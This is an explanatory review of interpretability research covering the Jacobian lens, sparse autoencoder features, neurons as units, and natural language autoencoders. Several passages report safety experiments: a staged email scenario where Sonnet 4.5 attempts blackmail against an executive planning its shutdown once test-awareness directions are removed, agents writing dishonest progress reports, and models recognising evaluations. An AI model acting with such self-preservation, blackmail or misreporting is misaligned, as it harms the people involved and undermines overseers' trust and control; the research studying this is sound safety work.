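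In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to assess the work, describes a simpler explanation that needs to be ruled out. When a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it might add a general "Frenchness" to the idea of a capital and get Paris, without working out France as a separate step. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer only because the vectors for France and Paris share that Frenchness.

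In that case, swapping the answers directly should work in the same layers as swapping the intermediate concepts, but in Sonnet 4.5 the intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Other examples fit the same sequence. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. When a model was about to rhyme "night" with "fight", swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

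A word in a vocabulary should also work in different sentences. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent to the ones that fit China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap, so the model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens.

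Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that far more of the network's components connect to J-space directions than to ordinary ones, in places about a hundred times as many. This fits the idea of a shared vocabulary, but strong connections to later layers are partly expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on later output.

### What works without the J-space

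The model can use information without relying on the J-lens vector for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer to "French" when it was asked to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout during all three tasks, but only the first two depended on its vector.

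In another task, the model had to keep the lines of a passage to a similar length, which required it to keep track of how many characters it had written. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readout during this task. Number words did appear when the model was asked how long a line was, and changing the forties to sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not move the line breaks. The model therefore represents line length in at least two ways, and the J-lens can read only one of them.

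To suppress the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They left out any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version of the test. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

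Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The distinction fits their examples, but they can't yet predict whether a new task will use flexible or automatic processing. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition.

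The division resembles one in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, making it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the two function similarly and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache go further in a commentary. They see strong evidence for this kind of global availability and preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and they consider the discovery a landmark under their functional definition of consciousness. They also list large differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body with pleasure and pain signals, no autonomous recurrent activity and no lasting memory of episodes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026)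 notes that the result concerns a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

### Tests on other models

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and explains why tokens might help to find it. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which will be relevant. Many later computations may use the same fact, so storing it in one consistent direction is efficient. One common use is to output the word, which gives that direction some connection to the token. On this view, J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses, and some of those directions will match no token.

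Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the Jacobian. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, although swaps had only a weak effect on which items the model named. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the set-up or because the model is weaker than Claude.

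In the most important case, the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. That may be right, but it means this replication cannot rule out the Frenchness explanation, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did rule out.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies Anthropic's recipe to three models, including looped ones, which pass an activation through the same layers repeatedly. On the looped models, the readout failed when the researchers used the last state as the target, so they used other points in the computation instead. Intervening along the resulting token directions changed what the models said and how they answered, in ways that matched the concepts involved. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026)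 applies a similar lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images as well as text. A Jacobian from a single prompt was enough to show the difference between early and late layers, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern as 1,000.

The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to compute the Jacobian made no real difference. Poor next-token prediction is not a failure by itself, since the J-lens was also the worst predictor in Claude. But it also did worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens, which is harder to explain for a method that averages over effects on later text. The comparison did not include tests for intermediate concepts or any swaps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the model may be too small to do much of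 the silent reasoning that the J-lens is meant to reveal.

### Steering with tokens

The J-lens supplies a steering vector for any token without requiring example texts. The token also serves as the vector's name, but that name may be misleading.

Gurnee and colleagues used such vectors in a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

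One interpretation is that these vectors represented the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial. Nanda suggests that removing the vector for "fake" may instead just stop the model from writing the word, and that the rest of the response may then change because the written reasoning no longer mentions a test. Nanda still expects removing the vectors to have some effect beyond this, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test.

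Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without asking. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the readout, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model left its score at 0.25. This is what we would expect if the words a model is ready to say also guide its silent processing, although Nanda thinks other theories of language models could have motivated the same experiment.

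Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found vectors in Qwen for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in its vocabulary. These tokens appeared in the readout on puns, crossword clues, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Without steering, Qwen recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The tokens may therefore label the model's attempt to work out what kind of text it is reading. The evidence is preliminary. The team hand-picked prompts where the tokens were prominent, and merely removing the directions had little effect, so subtracting them strongly may have disrupted the model in some other way.

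Removing a concept can fail even if its J-lens vector is named correctly, because the vector only approximates the model's own direction for that concept. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), its J-lens vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (5, 0). Removing the component along the J-lens vector gives (1.8, −2.4), which leaves 36% of the concept and adds an unrelated change of −2.4 in the second coordinate. Subtracting more of the vector removes the rest of the concept but makes the unrelated change larger. Such errors affect readouts less than interventions.

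The J-lens can also err because a Jacobian covers small changes to the activations in every direction, including directions that ordinary text never produces. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) separates movements along the surface where activations normally lie from movements that leave it. This distinction matters for Hewitt's question about which steering vectors are natural, because a J-lens vector can contain both kinds of movement.

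Researchers can also look for the directions with the largest effect on the output, whatever tokens they correspond to. The blog post *an exploration of the j lens* does this by applying singular value decomposition to the lens matrix. If the matrix were [3 0; 0 1], the first direction would be (1, 0), with a strength of 3, and the second would be (0, 1), with a strength of 1. The method orders the possible steering vectors by strength, and each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of them. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use a related method that measures the effect on a later layer instead of on tokens. Finding a set of vectors for a pair of layers takes about 15 forward passes. These vectors aren't labeled, so a researcher has to steer with each one to find out what it does.

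### Concepts longer than a token

The J-lens can name only what the tokenizer stores as a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Adding the two vectors doesn't solve this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that a sum gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, and that a good readout must also distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee". Zhang and McCoy raised the same problem with word order about activations in general. The problem affects the whole readout, since a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

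Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for how much activations vary in each direction, so that directions with more variation count for less. For example, if the difference is (2, 2) and the two components of the activations vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, the corrected vector is (0.5, 2).

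Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with the template lens changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer, probably because it is trained on contexts in which a word comes next and not on the word's effect on the model.

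An "oracle lens" extends this approach to whole phrases. One trained model proposes phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. The researchers can then test how well a sum of these vectors rebuilds the activation. On held-out text, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance after the same kind of correction. In the blackmail scenario, at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The model's ordinary continuation there was "2 hours ago".

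## Learned features and neurons as the units of an internal vocabulary

The J-lens starts from the tokenizer's list of tokens, so it has no entry for a concept without its own token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions from the model's activations, and people name the entries afterwards. The model's own neurons could also serve as entries, since each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. If either list is a vocabulary, its entries should mean the same thing from one text to the next, and compiling the list again should produce mostly the same entries.

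### Naming a learned feature

To name an SAE feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, gather the passages where the feature's value is highest, and have a person or another model describe what the passages share. They can then check the name by steering with the feature's decoder direction. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses this check in testing whether AI agents can do this kind of research. In the best-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

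Many feature names fit the texts that activate the feature but not the feature's effects. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept, while features with high output scores steered much better. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) cites earlier work in which even confident explanations of neurons had little causal effect. It also describes features that the model could lose one at a time without much harm, but not all together. Some concepts may therefore be spread across several features, so a name for any one of those features would be incomplete.

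A plausible name for a feature is also weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which SAE features received plausible automatic descriptions even though the SAEs were trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Presumably a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, so a feature can respond to the word and be given a sensible name.

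### Lists that change with size and training run

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that this number affects which features the SAE finds, and that features from SAEs of different sizes can be merged. For instance, a small SAE might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas and semicolons. It isn't obvious that either set of features matches the model's own divisions.

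The list also depends on the "seed", which sets the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and the SAEs shared just 30% of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

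The difference from 30% probably reflects the model and the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations each have 512 numbers. These SAEs keep only the k largest feature values at each token and set the rest to zero. In the table, a feature is stable if it had a match in each of two other training runs.

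| Features kept per token (k) | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Using 256 features to describe 512 numbers leaves far more freedom than using 64, so different runs can easily produce different descriptions. Unused features explain only part of the drop in stability, because only about 16% of regularly used features were stable at k = 256. Longer training improved stability at lower values of k.

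The unstable features seem to matter less to the model's predictions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while they mentioned phrases 4.1% of the time for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Deleting stable features also damaged the model's predictions much more, even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency.

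Unstable features aren't pure noise, however. Different SAEs may find the same small region of the activation space and divide it up differently. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each set has three directions at right angles, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the second, so none of them count as matches under the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in the real SAEs, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared but the region they jointly covered did. For these unstable features, it makes more sense to treat the region, rather than any single feature, as the unit.

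Lim and colleagues found that a researcher can partly predict from a single run which features are stable. Features with many close neighbours reappeared more reliably than isolated ones, perhaps because training produces many features for important subjects. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an isolated feature has no close neighbour that could replace it. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded features were not just matched by accident to a neighbour of their true counterpart.

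### Features that are active most of the time

An SAE's features are supposed to be sparse, but some are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. These "dense" features are hard to name because the texts that activate them have little in common, and researchers suspected they might be by-products of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B.

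Researchers took the dense features of an SAE at layer 25, removed their directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training method alone produced dense features, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had very few. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. The cause therefore lies in the model's activations. Training for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense features.

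Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an SAE can't use negative amounts. Suppose the model stores some quantity along (1, 0), and the quantity ranges from −3 to 3. The SAE needs two features for this single scale, one for (1, 0) and another for (−1, 0). A value of 2 activates the first at strength 2, and a value of −3 activates the second at strength 3. If the quantity is seldom close to zero, one of the two is nearly always active.

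Sun and colleagues could explain several types of dense feature:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. Features for paragraphs ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted artificially, so they seem to respond to real changes of paragraph.
- Some follow parts of speech.
- In late layers, some raise or lower the scores of all tokens with the same first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.
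- Some lie in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. One pair of these closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing the pair made the model more certain. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the final rescaling step, which suggests that the features work by making the activation longer and so lowering every score.

A model needs all of these at almost every token, which explains why the features are dense. The evidence is weaker for other types of dense feature. Some features in ignored directions had little effect on certainty. Another group mainly reconstructs the direction in which activations vary most, which describes how the activations are spread out but doesn't give the direction a meaning.

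Some features have a meaning that depends on the text. In one passage, a pair of opposite features at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and had a model judge which of the two topics the continuation was closer to. With examples from the same passage, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs, compared with 53% to 80% with examples from other passages. These features behave more like "this" and "that" than like nouns, and Hoang and colleagues call such roles "pointer-like". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might instead represent something general that nobody has recognised.

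### Forcing a model to use a fixed list

An SAE describes the activations of a model that has already been trained. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tried to make the model use a discrete vocabulary. They gave layers a "codebook" of vectors, called codes, replaced each activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, and finetuned the model to work under this restriction. Each code is either present or absent, with no amount attached. In a 410-million-parameter model, using eight codes for each attention head reduced next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an unrestricted model less than half the size. Some codes stood for topics such as dragons, and activating them made the model write about the topic. The resulting vocabulary is cleaner than an SAE's, but it describes the finetuned model rather than the original.

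### A neuron as a steering vector

An MLP neuron needs no second network to define it. As in Astra's edit of the small Qwen model, it acts as a steering vector w whose strength, the activation a, depends on the context. In many current models, including Llama and Qwen, the activation is the product of two readings of the incoming vector x:

a = s(g·x) × (u·x)

The first reading, g·x, acts as a gate. When it is negative, s(g·x) is close to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing. When g·x is positive, the sign of the second reading, u·x, determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of w. For example, if s(g·x) is 2 and u·x is −3, the neuron adds −6w. A neuron can therefore add a vector in either of two opposite directions, which researchers call its positive and negative poles.

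Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units for three reasons. A single neuron is often "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Representations also seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to depend on many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited all three objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They examined what each neuron adds as well as what activates it.

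One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in texts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron seems to have unrelated meanings, and an automatic description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. The useful activations are all negative, so the neuron contributes −w, and a researcher who looked only at w would miss the link to "John".

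Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against the first objection, but it concerns the neuron's output. The John neuron still combines unrelated inputs, so the word "John" isn't enough to explain why it is active. Contributions that match no token are also harder to judge with the J-lens.

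To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This supports nostalgebraist's explanation that the logit lens works on GPT-2 because vectors keep much the same coordinates throughout the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge could be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

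In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer open models and detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most strongly, and their J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Matching trained steering methods may be a modest achievement, since prompting beat all of them on AxBench. The result is still notable because the model already contains these vectors, while trained methods use vectors that researchers optimise for the purpose.

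Seeing which neurons had changed from the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The same approach suggested that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge, mainly hide it.

### Goodfire's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. He now thinks that he and others misread them, and that superposition was the wrong explanation (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026).

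Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its well-known neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now believes that the neuron detects a V shape they share. Another famous feature, for cars, seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, as though the network had stored it there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

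Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements from later research, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were responsible for mixed neurons, these neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

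For language models, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main role and another 7% have two related roles. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

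This last idea makes the 90% figure hard to assess. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related, almost any two uses might be related through some chain of steps. Observing neurons during training helps because it can show whether the branches grew in that order. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use it. Most neurons had a single role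 or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it was specific enough to be useful. A judge given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because one characteristic word may be enough, as it often was on AxBench. In a harder test, they removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

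### Replies to the essay

The news report on the essay also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. This doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, because a person could know what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

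The number of neurons involved is an obstacle to using them as a vocabulary. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. As Gemma 3 grows from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons it needs at each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three ordinary model families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody could read a list of 286,000 for every token.

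They also think the neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it receives. Goodfire also left one expert, which processes every token, out of its sparsity figure. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

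The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but they store only two concepts, and the two directions are at right angles. Cammarata may therefore be right that researchers were too quick to infer superposition from neurons that respond to several concepts.

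A lack of superposition in neurons would not rule it out in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Goodfire about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons share a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so if neurons are the words of the internal vocabulary, their vectors must overlap.

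Overlap makes it hard to work out how the units interact. Suppose one neuron adds w = (0.6, 0.8) and a later neuron reads the direction (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, which looks like a strong connection. But if the first neuron is active only in recipes and the second only in computer code, the connection never does anything. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic and expect interference to remain a problem even with a perfect list of features.

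## Training models to translate vectors into text

Somebody has to work out a name for each SAE feature or neuron, and a list of names doesn't show how the concepts in an activation fit together. Another approach is to train a language model to take a vector as input and describe it in sentences. Sentences can relate several concepts, but they are harder to check than a dot product.

### Placing an activation in a prompt

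The simplest version needs no training. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) take an activation from one prompt, insert it into a second prompt that asks for an interpretation, and let the model continue. Kaplan and colleagues' test of whole words worked in much the same way, with "Repeat this word twice" as the second prompt. But ordinary training never gives a model its own middle-layer activations as inputs, so it may describe them poorly.

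Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations, using conversations in which an instruction reveals the right answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this data, in which a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The trained model receives an activation from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The right answer is that the assistant presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call such models activation oracles and found that their answers improve if they first learn to reproduce the text that led to an activation.

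This training works only where researchers already know what an activation should contain. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, simply rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

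### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but it uses an English description in place of a list of features:

activation h → verbalizer → description → reconstructor → rebuilt activation ĥ

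The verbalizer and the reconstructor are both modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction to write a description, with h in place of one token's embedding, and generates four or five short passages. The reconstructor stops after the layer h came from. It receives the description but never h or the original text. A learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into ĥ.

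Training starts with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read many pieces of text and inferred what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Without this step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense.

In the second stage, both parts train on new activations to reduce

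error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. Suppose an activation h is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns one description into (1, 0) and another into (0.8, 0.6). The squared errors are 0.8 and 0.08, so reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the second. The reconstructor also adjusts its weights to bring both results closer to h. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the writing style it learned by imitation.

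The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average error is 0.08 and the average squared distance is 0.4, the FVE is 0.8. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the mean activation would score 0. The method scales every activation to length one, so the descriptions can reflect an activation's direction but not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that length also affects a model's output.

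### Tests on Claude and Qwen

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Imitation alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They also ran five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user trait that the context implies. Scores improved during training for all three models, but some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. This NLA scored best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, although the three models differ too much for a clean comparison. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain correct information, but not that they contain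 anything beyond what the text provides.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found cases where the descriptions do add something. They trained NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B and asked Qwen when a book excerpt was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and with nearly every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. This advantage may not last as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when reading only the text.

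A description can also produce a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which fits the model's usual second line about a starving rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and computed

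Δ = (activation rebuilt from the edited description) − (activation rebuilt from the original)

Adding enough of Δ at the end of the first line stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description contained the word "mouse", so Δ may simply have made that word more likely.

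A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were described as penalised, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. It is hard to see how making the word "penalty" more likely could cause this change. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

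Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a weaker interpretation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. That would show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a vector with a suitable effect, but not that the original description was correct and the model believed even numbers were rewarded.

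The same difficulty affects a test that used an ordinary steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed a vector for "this is a test" from pairs of prompts. On six sets of questions, adding it made the NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6 mention a test more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The NLA therefore responds to whatever the vector represents, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

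Anthropic already uses NLAs to investigate new Claude models before release, mainly as a source of hypotheses that researchers then check in other ways.

### How false descriptions survive training

The training objective compares two vectors without checking whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. Their example is a description with two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If so, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt vector. If the rebuilt vector stayed the same, the false description would score as well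 as the true one.

A false detail can improve the score. For a text about Korean history, an NLA produced a description with the false claim that the text referred to a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The name still helps the reconstructor identify the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this effect by deleting single claims from descriptions and measuring how much the error increased. Deleting true claims increased it most, but deleting false claims on a related subject increased it more than deleting false claims on unrelated subjects. The pattern was noisy, and NLAs made false claims at about the same rate throughout training.

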